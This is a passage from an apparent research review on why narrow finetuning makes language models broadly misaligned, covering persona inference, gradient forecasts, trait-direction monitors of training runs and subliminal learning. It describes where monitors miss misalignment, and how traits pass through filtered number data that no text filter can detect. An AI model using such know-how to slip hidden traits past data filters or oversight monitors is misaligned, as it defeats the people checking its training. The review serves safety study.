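These findings suggest that pretraining leaves the model with a direction that strongly affects its predictions and makes many kinds of bad answers more likely. A small change along this direction would make all of these more likely, including bad medical answers. A change confined to medicine would need larger weights for the same drop in loss. Gradient descent starts from no change and follows the steepest descent, so it would reach the general solution first. In the two-weight model, this corresponds to a large s.

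Part of the efficiency advantage comes from the comparison itself, because the narrow model had to satisfy an extra constraint, and the best solution under a constraint can't beat the best one without it. It would be more informative to know whether the gap is wide for datasets that cause broad misalignment and small for those that don't. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether their measures predict how a model will generalise, that the measures lack a strong theoretical basis, and that they ran no pretraining experiments to support their hypotheses about pretraining.

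Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a less harmful solution without adding a penalty. They finetuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under various learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate, hoping that some run would fit the data as well as the others but stay better aligned. None did so by a meaningful margin. When one run had a lower training loss than another, its harmlessness score on 320 questions about harm was at most 2.14 points higher on a 100-point scale.

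This result is consistent with the claim that the narrow solution is hard to reach, but it is a weak test because all the schedules start from the same model, follow the gradients of the same loss, and produced similar training curves.

### Overlapping features and overlapping prompts

Gouki Minegishi and colleagues (2026) propose a geometric explanation based on superposition, the idea that a model stores more features than its residual stream has dimensions. More than d directions can't all be orthogonal in a space of d dimensions, so some features must overlap. If training moves an activation a distance s along a feature u, its projection on another feature v changes by

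s (u·v)

where u and v have length 1. If u stands for bad medical advice and v for malice, and the two have a positive cosine, strengthening the first also strengthens the second.

Crowding alone, however, produces very little overlap between features. If a model packs 100,000 features into 5,120 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine between them must be at least 0.0136. Random directions would overlap about as much, and individual cosines can be positive or negative. The explanation therefore works only if the features for bad advice lie much closer to malice than crowding requires. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, Minegishi's group compared training data with a harmful direction and confirmed that a shared geometric space pushes the model's output toward harm. This doesn't explain why pretraining put these features so close together.

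Prompts can overlap, just as features can. A weight update carries over mainly to tokens with similar inputs, so finetuning should shift a new prompt's activations more if they resemble those of the training prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar idea on two Qwen models. They found the 128 main directions of variation in the original model's activations on the training prompts, and measured how much of each test prompt's activation lay within them. They then finetuned the model and checked how well the main directions of the activation shifts on the training prompts could reconstruct the shift on each test prompt.

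Prompts with more overlap shifted more like the training prompts did. At layer 32 of 64, using the last token of each prompt, overlap explained 84% of the variation in how well the reconstruction worked, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. At the last layer, it explained only 26%. These figures are averages over three combinations of model, training data and test questions. They concern the direction of the shift, which need not be toward malice.

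Li and colleagues found that finetuned models gave more evil answers to prompts that were more similar to the training prompts. They took 822 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, all of which a model could plausibly answer in an evil way. For each prompt, they measured the cosine distance between its activation in the original model and the average activation of the training prompts. After finetuning, the rank correlation between this distance and the evil score averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

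The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well one could predict a single answer, because it was calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where it was strongest. For the three advice datasets, prompts closer to the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for an evil answer. This doesn't explain the result for insecure code, where the researchers found no strong link between distance and open-endedness.

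The form of the training data also had a large effect. When Li and colleagues compared the same content written as advice and as code, the code version caused 52.5% less misalignment on average. The test questions resemble requests for advice, so we would expect this difference if the effect of finetuning spreads through similar prompts.

Similarity only partly explains the evil score. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a test question often changed the score considerably, but the change in distance barely predicted whether it rose or fell. A direction fitted to the evil scores of the 822 prompts predicted these changes better, with rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.75.

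### What bad data imply about their author

Mohammed Nadaf sets out two broader accounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. In the inference account, bad training data are evidence about who is speaking. The argument has three premises:

1. Authors' traits tend to go together across topics, so pretraining gives the model a representation of the kind of author it is imitating.
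2. Competently written but harmful answers are more likely to come from a reckless or malicious author than from a careful one.
3. The model uses the same representation of the author on every topic, so a change to it shows up everywhere.

According to the accumulation account, narrow training has broad effects as a by-product of optimisation. Gradient updates change weights that help with the narrow task, and some of those weights also affect unrelated behaviour. The two-weight model is a simple example.

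A calculation shows how ordinary gradient descent could perform such an inference. Suppose the model's probability for a text y is a mixture over possible authors a:

p(y) = Σₐ πₐ p(y | a)

Let each weight πₐ come from a softmax over adjustable scores zₐ. (A softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to one.) Differentiating the loss L = −log p(y) gives

−∂L/∂zₐ = p(a | y) − πₐ

The push on an author's score is the probability of that author after seeing the text, minus the probability before. If the model gives a reckless author a probability of 0.01, and a harmful answer is 20 times as likely from that author as from the rest, the probability rises to 0.168 and the push is +0.158. If the prompt asks for flawed code for a security course, a careful author would write it too, so the text is no evidence about the author and the push is zero. This is why framing insecure code as educational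 should prevent most of the misalignment.

Real models may not work like this mixture, but Nadaf found some support for the first premise. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process identical responses after two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a careful one. For each of medicine, finance, sport and code, he took the main directions of the differences in activations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the four sets of directions had an average overlap of 0.51, against 0.0008 for random ones. Most of this overlap lay outside a comparable set of directions for writing style. The model therefore has a representation of reckless speakers that is partly shared across these domains before any finetuning on bad data. Because Nadaf used an instruction-tuned model, this doesn't show that pretraining created the representation.

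Vetter and colleagues traced the features behind emergent misalignment to pretraining documents about villains and domination. Finetuning on those human-written documents didn't reliably cause broad misalignment, but finetuning on synthetic instruction-response pairs made from the same content did. On the inference account, this is because a malicious reply to a user is much stronger evidence about the assistant than a story about a villain. But the synthetic pairs are also closer in form to the test questions, so overlap between the training and test prompts could also explain the result.

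Other findings are harder to explain by the model inferring what kind of author wrote the data. Zhang and colleagues finetuned models on chemistry answers from StackOverflow. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, as expected, but so did the most upvoted ones, to a lesser degree. Upvoted answers give the model little reason to infer a malicious author. Further training may erode some of the model's earlier safety training, whatever the data contain.

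Li and colleagues argue that finetuning on narrow data does not cause a general change of persona. They compared four models finetuned on insecure code with the original models under a system prompt telling them to be evil. On 2,000 unfiltered prompts, a prompt's distance from the training data had an average correlation of −0.75 with the finetuned models' evil scores, but only −0.08 with the prompted models' scores. The correlations for individual prompted models varied widely, from −0.66 to +0.69. Still, finetuning evidently doesn't make the model equally evil on all prompts. These results would also fit a persona that becomes active more often on prompts that resemble the training data, which the inference account could accommodate.

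### The same amount of bad data in four domains

The inference account predicts that bad data will do more harm when spread across several domains. A speaker who gives bad advice only about medicine might have a blind spot. If the speaker also gives bad advice about finance, sport and code, general recklessness becomes a simpler explanation than four separate blind spots.

Nadaf tested this with about 230,000 tokens of bad responses, split evenly between the four domains. His main measure, which he calls transport, was the rise in the log-probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions, compared with the original model. A rise of one nat, the unit he uses, makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely.

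Adding up the effects of single-domain training does not give a useful baseline. Models trained on one domain with a quarter of the token budget each reached 109 to 123 nats, and using the full budget hardly changed this. The four effects add up to 472 nats, far more than any trained model reached. Nadaf therefore merged the four LoRA adapters by adding their weight changes, without further training. He also trained a comparison model on four harmless datasets of the same total size.

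| Model | Rise for misaligned answers (nats) | Rise for aligned answers (nats) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all four bad domains together | 128.2 | 83.9 | 44.4 |
| Four single-domain adapters merged | 115.6 | 62.1 | 53.5 |
| Trained on four harmless datasets | 115.2 | 77.2 | 38.0 |

Joint training gave 12.6 nats more transport than merging adapters (95% interval 9.3 to 16.0). Nadaf counts this in favour of the inference account, although it is well below the 44.1 nats he had set in advance as the threshold for a large effect. Among pairs of domains, joint training on finance and sport gave about 6 nats more than merging their adapters, while two pairs that included code showed no gain.

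The sign reverses on the full margin, which subtracts the rise for aligned answers. On that measure, joint training scored 9.2 nats below merging because it also made the aligned answers much more likely. Nadaf chose transport as the primary measure before the run, so he couldn't have picked it for its result. But he hasn't identified why the aligned answers became more likely, and a developer would care about the balance between the two kinds of answer.

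Training on the harmless datasets produced 115.2 nats of transport, yet a judge rated only 1.0% of that model's answers as broadly misaligned, against 26.9% for the model trained on four bad domains. Most transport therefore has little to do with misbehaviour. The judged rates don't settle the question of spreading either. The single-domain models averaged 15.4%, but the difference from 26.9% could be chance (p = 0.15), and the model trained on just code and finance reached 41.0%.

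It is also unclear whether the merged model shows what accumulation predicts. If the two-weight model is extended to four topics, each with its own input, four separate runs would each raise the shared weight to 0.5, for a merged total of 2. Joint training would stop at 0.8, because progress on one topic reduces the remaining error on the others. The two procedures therefore differ even though nothing in the model represents an author. Badness on a new topic would also rise from 0.5 after training on one topic to 0.8 after joint training on four. This model doesn't explain the 12.6 nats, since it predicts a larger effect from merging than from joint training. But it shows that accumulation can also make the effect of bad data spread further when the data cover more topics.

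### No flat direction in the loss

If the original model's loss were flat along the misalignment direction, finetuning could move a long way along it without disturbing anything else the model had learned. Nadaf treats this as a prediction of the strongest version of the inference account. To test it, he took eight directions in weight space from the updates of three misaligned models, and moved the original model along each of them. He measured the KL divergence between the original and the altered model's predictions on 64 texts. This divergence is zero at the starting point, and for a small step ε it grows as

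KL ≈ c εᵝ

An exponent β of 2 means an ordinary curved minimum, and a higher exponent means a flat direction. The fitted exponent was 2.001 for the misalignment directions and 2.002 for random directions. When Nadaf tested the fitting procedure on an artificial curve with an exponent of 4, it returned 4.00, so it could have detected a flat direction.

The eight directions were unusually steep. Their total curvature was 6.92 times that of random directions, and most of it lay in a few of them. A small weight change along these directions therefore alters the model's predictions a lot, which is close to what Soligo and colleagues mean by significance. This result doesn't conflict with their finding on stability, because they measured loss on the bad training data after finetuning, while Nadaf measured changes to the original model's predictions.

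The comparison with random directions is weak, though, because finetuning selects weight changes that affect the output, and most random changes barely affect it. Directions from a harmless finetuning run might be just as steep, and Nadaf lists that comparison among the controls he didn't run.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The explanations are partly compatible. A representation of the author could be what makes the general solution efficient, and bad advice and malice could overlap because the same authors produce both. The explanations make different predictions only when the evidence about the author changes while the similarity between training and test prompts stays the same.

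An experiment could test both explanations by putting the same harmful answers in two formats, one close to the test questions and one far from them. Within each format, the prompts would include a note that either gives an innocent reason for the harm or leaves it unexplained, with both versions equal in length and similar in wording. If the misalignment spreads because the model infers something about the author, the innocent reason should remove most of it in both formats. If it spreads because the training prompts overlap with the test prompts, format should matter and the reason should make little difference. The existing studies each vary only one of these factors. Betley's educational control changes the reason, and Li and colleagues' rewritten datasets change the format.

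The result would have to show up in judged answers as well as log-probabilities, and in a model that becomes strongly misaligned. In Nadaf's finetuning runs on code, misalignment was so rare that the judged answers didn't show the expected difference between insecure code and its educational version.

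## What the first training step says about the finished model

A gradient measured before finetuning describes only the first step of a run that may have hundreds. Using it to predict the finished model assumes that later steps will be roughly similar. They may not be, because the gradients change as the model learns, the optimiser modifies them, and the feature direction may change too.

### How later gradients can differ from the first

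Training shrinks the gradients that it follows, and the gradient component along "evil" in Grant and colleagues' run had even changed sign by the end. A new component can also appear where there was none. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at zero, and the finetuning loss is

L = ½(a − 1)² + ½b² − ½ab

At the start, the gradient is −1 for a and 0 for b, so the first step changes only a. Once a has risen, the last term in the loss pushes b up too, and training ends at a = 4/3 and b = 2/3. If a higher b makes the model less safe, the first gradient does not show that training will reduce safety.

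Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that harmless finetuning damages safety in this way. After a short training time t, the weights θ are approximately

θ(t) ≈ θ(0) − t g + ½ t² Hg

where g is the first weight gradient and H is the Hessian of the finetuning loss. In the two-weight example, the last term moves b by t²/4. Springer and colleagues are concerned with a few sensitive directions in weight space, along which a small change strongly alters the model's predictions on safe answers. The harm grows with the square of the movement along them. If g has no component there but Hg does, the movement grows with t² and the harm with t⁴. Doubling the training time then multiplies the harm by sixteen.

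They call the damage inevitable, but the proof assumes that Hg points strongly enough into the sensitive directions. Calculating Hg for their language models would have taken too much compute, so they haven't shown that real finetuning meets this condition. They did measure how much the final weight changes of two small models overlapped with the sensitive directions. Under full finetuning, the overlap was clearly higher for harmful data and bad advice than for ordinary harmless data. Under LoRA, the overlap didn't track harmfulness. It can't be used to forecast the result either, because it can only be calculated from the finished weights.

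*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also casts doubt on forecasts from the first gradients. Benign finetuning is commonly thought to weaken safety because a small subset of examples has gradients that conflict with it. The paper concludes that such a conflict is sufficient but not necessary, so a dataset could pass a gradient filter and still weaken safety.

### From the gradient to the optimiser's update

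*Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories* (Xu, 2026) compares gradients with AdamW's updates in two-layer transformers learning arithmetic modulo 97. Xu took the main directions of the attention weights' gradients over 20 successive checkpoints, and those of the actual changes in the weights, then moved the weights slightly along each direction and measured how much this changed the way the model's answer depended on its input.

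In models that learned a single operation, such as addition, the gradient directions had up to about 120 to 220 times the effect of a random direction, depending on the operation. The update directions had at most 3 to 9 times the effect of a random direction. In a model that learned four operations at once, the update directions had less effect than random ones, but gradients computed separately for each operation had 20 to 45 times the effect of a random direction.

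Xu concludes that researchers should use gradients rather than updates to study how features form. This is a problem for forecasting, because the weights move along the updates. The problem may be worse for a mixed finetuning dataset, whose gradients point in different directions, as those of the four operations do.

However, the size of the gap is partly an artefact. Xu acknowledges that the gradient and the measure of its effect come from the same derivatives, so a large value is almost guaranteed. Xu also used much stronger weight decay than is normal for finetuning. Restricting the attention updates to three directions made the models learn about 2.3 times faster, whether Xu chose the directions from the training run or at random, so the directions indicate that a feature is forming but don't seem to cause it.

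### A forecast from the first Adam step

Nadaf, in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested a forecast that takes the optimiser into account. Because Adam's first step depends almost only on the sign of each weight's gradient, its direction for a dataset D is

u_D = −sign(∇L_D)

where Nadaf computes the gradient from 64 examples. Taking the sign also removes differences in gradient size, which may only reflect how surprising a dataset is to the model.

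He measured the effect of this step on a margin between two answers to a question unrelated to the training data:

M = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)

Both answers come from the same pool, written by three misaligned models, and have similar lengths, so the margin is less likely to reflect only writing style. Nadaf groups the 195 pairs by prompt into 75 clusters. The original model's margin averages −79 nats, meaning it gives the aligned answers much higher probability. He used a margin because it has a gradient, whereas the percentage of misaligned answers doesn't. That percentage was also zero in 400 answers from the original model, so there was nothing to compare.

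The first-step reading is the inner product

R = ⟨∇M, u_D⟩

If R is positive, the first step makes the misaligned answer more likely relative to the aligned one. Nadaf computed R on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for Betley's insecure code and for the educational version, which contains the same code. R was higher for the insecure code in 69% of clusters, and the average difference was 1.3 million nats per unit step. A unit step would change every weight by 1, which no training run does. For a step one millionth that size, the difference is 1.3 nats.

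This difference is very unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.0001), but it is only about 7% of the level that the two datasets share. Their readings correlated at 0.99 across clusters, and Nadaf could detect the difference because he compared the two datasets on the same prompts. If he had drawn a random cluster for each dataset, the insecure-code reading would be higher only about 54% of the time.

The shared level has little to do with bad data. The table gives the average cosine between the margin's gradient and various directions in weight space:

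| Direction | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Step on the misaligned answers themselves | 0.0734 |
| First step on insecure code with prompts and answers mismatched | 0.0317 |
| First step on harmless chat | 0.0235 |
| First step on insecure code | 0.0194 |
| First step on secure code | 0.0184 |
| First step on educational insecure code | 0.0179 |
| Finished weight changes of three misaligned models | 0.0028 to 0.0037 |
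| Random direction | 0.000003 |

These averages cover all 195 pairs. When each prompt cluster counts once, the averages are 0.0233 for harmless chat and 0.0192 for insecure code. A developer who ranked datasets by this number would therefore reject harmless chat before insecure code. Nadaf hasn't established why every real text pushes the margin up.

The weight changes of the finished misaligned models had cosines five to seven times smaller than that of the first step on insecure code. The comparison isn't quite fair, because those models were trained on bad advice about medicine, finance and sport rather than on code. The margin could also have risen despite the small cosines, since a large weight change can raise it a lot even at a wide angle. But the weights of a misaligned model evidently don't have to move in the direction that would raise the margin fastest at the start.

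### How well the forecast held up

To test the forecast, Nadaf finetuned the model three times on each of the two datasets and measured the margins again at six checkpoints. Across the 75 clusters, the correlation between the first-step reading and the actual change in the margin stayed between 0.77 and 0.80 from step 20 to step 375, and the slope hardly changed either.

The forecast holds for 375 steps, but most of the movement was over by step 20. For insecure code, the margin had risen by an average of 37.4 nats at step 20 and 39.5 nats at step 375. Forecasting the end of the run was therefore hardly more difficult than forecasting the first 20 steps.

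The first-step reading mostly predicts how easily each prompt's margin moves, since the reading from one dataset predicted the changes under the other dataset nearly as well. Length may explain part of this, because the margin sums over the tokens of an answer, so pairs of longer answers will tend to have both larger gradients and larger changes. Training on the educational code also raised the margin, by 35.0 nats, but the order of the two datasets at least agrees with the first-step reading.

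The first-step reading doesn't match the answers the models gave. A judge rated 1.8 to 5.2% of answers as misaligned after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the educational version. A developer relying on the first-step reading might therefore have wrongly expected the insecure-code model to behave worse. All these rates are low, so the comparison is weak evidence about datasets that cause strong misalignment.

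The measured step also covers around ten billion weights, whereas the finetuning runs trained LoRA adapters, so it isn't the actual first step of those runs. This difference makes the high correlation somewhat more encouraging.

Nadaf tested a behavioural margin, but the same calculation would work for a feature direction. Replacing M with f = v·h(x′), the activation along the feature on a new prompt x′, and computing ⟨∇f, u_D⟩ would give the first-order effect of one Adam step on this activation. Unlike the gradient component along the feature, this estimate would account for the new prompt, the shared weights and the optimiser. It would be most useful for comparing two versions of the same data, as Nadaf did with the margin when he found that a prompt excusing the bad behaviour lowered the first-step reading.

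### Adding up influence over a whole run

Instead of extrapolating from the first step, one can repeat the measurement at every step and add up the results. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, use this to explain how a feature arose. For a feature direction w, they define the mismatch between the current weights θ and the final weights θ* as

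R(θ) = ½ (w·h(θ) − w·h(θ*))²

where h(θ) is the activation that the weights θ produce for a given input. The mismatch is zero at the end of training. Each small step of gradient descent lowers it by about η ∇R·∇L, so the reductions over all the steps add up to the mismatch at the start:

R(θ₀) ≈ η Σₜ ∇R(θₜ)·∇L(θₜ)

This R is unrelated to Nadaf's first-step reading. Because ∇L is a sum, each part of it has its own share of the total. Rofin and colleagues split it into three parts, according to how the loss depends on the activation at a given token and layer:

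- **Direct:** the activation helps predict the very next token.
- **Pre-cached:** later tokens read the activation through attention, and it helps predict what follows them.
- **Shared:** the gradient doesn't pass through this activation at all, but it changes weights that the model also uses to compute it.

They separate the parts by recomputing the gradient with the path through the activation blocked. For Adam, they keep a separate running average for each of the three parts, so that the parts add up to the optimiser's actual step.

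The activation gradient at a token contains the direct and pre-cached parts but leaves out the shared part, which comes from the cross-token terms in the formula for one training step. The decomposition therefore measures how much a gradient component along a feature can miss. Rofin and colleagues applied it to a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello and represents the state of each square internally. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the influence of each part on these representations:

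| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The shared part contributed about as much as the direct part to the features for squares that mattered to the next move, and more than any other part to the features for squares that didn't. Measuring only activation gradients would have missed about half of what built the first group of features and most of what built the second. This model learned its features from scratch, whereas finetuning mostly strengthens or weakens existing ones, so the shares may be different in finetuning.

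The method also explains a run only after it has finished. Rofin and colleagues train a model once to obtain θ*, then repeat the entire run with the same random seed and data order to compute the influences. With a persona vector v from the original model, one could skip the first run and add up the changes in v·h at each step. This is TracIn with a feature in place of the test loss. It would show which examples produced a finetuning shift, but it would still require training the model.

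### How stable the directions are

A forecast along v also assumes that v still stands for the same trait at the end of training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied this over pretraining, which is much longer than any finetuning run. They built persona vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of training, although humour remained weak to the end. The early vectors could still steer the finished chat model after supervised finetuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Results on a second model, Apertus-8B, were similar.

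The directions did move during pretraining, however, and the earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones, an angle of more than 70 degrees. A vector can therefore steer a model well and still be far from the model's current direction for the trait. Rotation matters more for gradients than for steering, because with gradient components as small as 0.01, even a modest rotation of v could change their sign. A short finetuning run probably rotates v much less, since most of the movement came early in pretraining and successive checkpoints had similar vectors. Rebuilding the persona vector from the finetuned model would be an easy way to check.

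Different finetuning runs can move a model in similar directions. Nadaf compared the activation shifts of three models finetuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice about extreme sports. The similarity between the shifts' directions was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. Training on the financial advice raised the misalignment margin on medical prompts by 51 nats, while training on the medical advice raised it on financial prompts by only 11 nats.

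All three models started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and learned from advice, so the figure of 0.90 isn't evidence about other base models or about code. Li and colleagues compared medical advice with insecure code and found a cosine near zero, which suggests that the agreement wouldn't extend to code.

Random adapters are also a lenient comparison, since harmless finetuning might move a model the same way. Huy Nghiem and colleagues found signs of this. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* tracked how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters shifted along seven trait directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. One axis accounted for 78.6% of the variation between runs, and it barely changed when any one dataset was left out. But in the Llama and Gemma models, training on harmless maths problems moved the activations in almost the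 same direction as training on bad medical advice, though by a different amount.

### Predicting which questions go wrong

A model's activations on a prompt before finetuning partly predict how it will answer that prompt afterwards. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues projected the original model's activations on test questions onto 150 random directions. A regression on these projections explained 20 to 50% of the variation in alignment scores after finetuning. They used two sets of questions, 320 about harm and 1,414 of the kind users commonly ask.

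This agrees with Nadaf's finding that some prompts move more easily than others. It also has the same limitation, because it predicts which questions will get worse answers once a model is misaligned, but not whether a dataset will misalign the model, which a developer needs to know first. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the original model alone determined the scores, finetuning it on different datasets would give nearly identical results for every question, which it does not.

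### Monitoring a run in progress

Two measurements that don't use feature directions have turned out to be poor signals of when misalignment begins. Turner and colleagues had reported a spike in gradient size and a sudden turn in the path of a small LoRA adapter. *An Emergent Mirage* looked for both while finetuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice.

To detect a turn, the researchers took the adapter's weights five steps before and five steps after each checkpoint, subtracted the checkpoint's own weights from both, and computed the cosine between the two differences. The cosine is −1 on a straight path and +1 at a complete reversal. It spiked around step 200 of the first phase, but the spike didn't coincide with a change in the misalignment rate, and it didn't recur when the model became misaligned again. No clear spike in the gradients marked the onset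 of misalignment either. The gradients were smaller on the safe data than on the risky data, but the size of a gradient mainly depends on how much of the data the model has yet to fit, whether the data are good or bad.

Nghiem and colleagues did better by measuring movement along chosen directions. For each of their four models, they used runs on four datasets to fit a regression that estimates the misalignment rate from the seven trait shifts. They then tested it on 468 checkpoints from runs on three other datasets. They counted 217 of these checkpoints as dangerous because more than 6% of their answers were misaligned.

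| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| "Evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Main axis of the trait shifts | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Size of the activation shift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Size of the LoRA weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% |

The "evil" vector caught almost as many dangerous checkpoints as the seven directions together, but it raised far more false alarms. The number of directions doesn't explain the full set's advantage, because a monitor using seven random directions missed 43.9% of the dangerous checkpoints.

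The researchers also had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each prompt in a dataset of dangerous advice about extreme sports, then finetuned the models separately on the dangerous and safe versions. In the Llama model, the safe version caused 72% as much movement as the dangerous one. But after finetuning on the safe version, at most 0.46% of any model's answers were misaligned, compared with 7.4 to 26.4% after the dangerous one. The monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones.

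The monitor detects misalignment but gives little advance warning. Across 24 runs that became dangerous, it flagged 4 before the misalignment rate crossed the threshold, 16 at the same checkpoint, and 4 later.

The monitor also depends heavily on its calibration. When Nghiem and colleagues applied monitors from the smaller models to Qwen2.5-14B, the same type of regression missed every dangerous checkpoint, and it still missed 16.4% after recalibration on that model. Monitors calibrated on LoRA runs missed over 21% under full finetuning, and they failed on models that were already misaligned at the start. Calibration requires finetuning the model on some data that make it misaligned.

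A short trial run might be a useful compromise between measuring the gradient at step zero and monitoring the whole run. In Nadaf's experiments, nearly all of the margin's movement happened within twenty steps, and in Nghiem and colleagues' full-finetuning runs, the trait shifts levelled off within ten. A developer could train a copy of the model for that long and measure the shift directly, without assuming anything about Jacobians or Adam. The shift would be hard to interpret, though, because harmless training can also move activations a long way.

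## Training data that show no sign of the trait

Some training data can give a model a trait that nobody could find by reading the data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. When they finetuned a fresh copy of the same model on those numbers, the copy came to prefer owls too. They named this subliminal learning, and Nature published the work in 2026. The model that writes the data is called the teacher, and the model finetuned on the data is called the student.

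Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, followed the same procedure:

1. The teacher is an ordinary chat model with a system prompt such as "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." It answers requests for number sequences.
2. The researchers discard any answer that isn't in the right format or that might refer to cats.
3. They finetune a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the system prompt.
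4. They ask this student 50 questions about its favourite animal.

When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was both teacher and student, training on the teacher's numbers raised the share of answers naming cats from 2.0% to 67.7%, averaged over six runs. The same numbers changed the rate by less than four percentage points in Qwen2.5 models of other sizes, and never raised it by more than 0.7 points. Preferences didn't pass between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. The numbers therefore carry a signal that affects only a copy of the teacher. A text filter can't find this signal, and projection scores may miss it too.

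### A theorem about one small step

Cloud and colleagues proved that a shared starting point is enough to give the effect a definite sign. Let both models start from the weights θ₀. Let f(x) be the model's raw outputs on an input x, from which a softmax computes the probabilities p, and let K be the matrix of derivatives of these outputs with respect to the weights. The proof then has four steps:

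1. The teacher acquires its trait through a small weight change Δ_T. On any input, its outputs change by about KΔ_T.
2. The student minimises the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities p_T and its own. The derivative of this loss with respect to the student's outputs is p − p_T. Because the two models differ only by the teacher's small change, this is approximately −FKΔ_T, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ converts a change in outputs into a change in probabilities.
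3. By the chain rule, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the student's weights by Δ_S ≈ η KᵀFKΔ_T.
4. The dot product of the two weight changes is therefore

Δ_S·Δ_T ≈ η (KΔ_T)ᵀF(KΔ_T) ≥ 0

For any vector a, aᵀFa is the variance of a's entries under the probabilities p, so it can't be negative. This means that, to first order, the student never moves away from the teacher. If the teacher's own change was a gradient step on some trait loss, the student's step can't raise that loss either. The result holds for every input x, so even numbers or random noise can serve as training data.

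The student's trait moves in the same direction as the teacher's whether the link between the trait and the training outputs is positive or negative, because the link enters the formula twice and its sign cancels. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, with trait strength a − b and output a + 2b on number prompts. The teacher strengthens the trait by moving its weights by (0.1, −0.1), which lowers its number output by 0.1. A student trained by gradient descent to copy the lower output moves its weights along (−1, −2), which raises a − b. If the number output were 2a + b instead, the teacher's change would raise it, the student would move along (2, 1), and a − b would again rise.

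The theorem doesn't determine the size of the effect. The dot product can be zero, and a positive one may be too small to change any answer. If the two models start from different weights, the formula contains two different matrices K, and the product is no longer a variance. The student could then move toward or away from the trait.

The theorem also covers only one step of plain gradient descent on the teacher's exact probabilities. Students in the language experiments usually take hundreds of Adam steps on sampled text that has been filtered. The hardest difference to reconcile with the theorem is that most of their teachers have exactly the same weights as the students and differ only by a system prompt. These teachers have no Δ_T, so the theorem applies only insofar as some small weight change would have the same effect as the prompt.

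### A weak agreement over hundreds of steps

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests whether the agreement between teacher and student lasts beyond the first step. It uses an experiment from Cloud and colleagues in which a small network that classifies MNIST digits has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits with the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights and learns only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of pure noise.

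The student never trained on a digit or on a digit output, yet it correctly classified an average of 55.28% of test digits over 100 runs, compared with about 10% by chance. Accuracy ranged from 26% to 76% across runs.

At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient of the student's training loss with the gradient of a trait loss, the classification error on held-out digits. The two gradients had a positive dot product on 78% of steps, with an average cosine of 0.0075. This is small, but well above the roughly 0.002 typical of a random direction in a network with about 270,000 weights.

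As in TracIn, the effects of these dot products add up over the steps, so a weak but consistent push can matter. If each of the run's roughly 290 steps had length 1 and the trait gradient kept its direction, the average push would move the student 290 × 0.0075 ≈ 2.2 along that direction. The cosine was positive on 78% of steps, which suggests that the push varies by about 0.01 from step to step, and 290 independent fluctuations of that size would add up to only about 0.17. These numbers are only illustrative, because the real trait gradient turns during training and Adam changes the steps. In the actual runs, the digit loss fell fastest early on, when the agreement was strongest.

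To find out whether the agreement causes the learning, Kitkana and Arora removed it. Whenever the two gradients had a positive dot product, they replaced the training gradient g with

g − (g·g_trait / ‖g_trait‖²) g_trait

which is orthogonal to the trait gradient. Accuracy fell to 10.14%, while the student matched the three extra outputs as well as before. This is unsurprising, since removing a component with a cosine of 0.0075 costs less than a hundredth of a percent of the first-order progress on the training loss.

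However, this intervention does more than cancel the agreement, because it removes the pushes toward the trait but keeps the pushes away from it, which occur on about a fifth of the steps. The student therefore received a net push away from the trait, and its loss on digits rose markedly. Removing the trait component of the gradient at every step, whatever its sign, would be a fairer test. The method also requires the trait gradient, so it can't protect against a trait that nobody suspects.

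Temporarily weakening the agreement was not enough. Kitkana and Arora tried liminal training, which penalises the student for moving away from its original outputs during the first epoch and then gradually lifts the penalty. The agreement fell at first, but the student caught up as the penalty faded and reached 48.97%.

### Learning the teacher's steering vector

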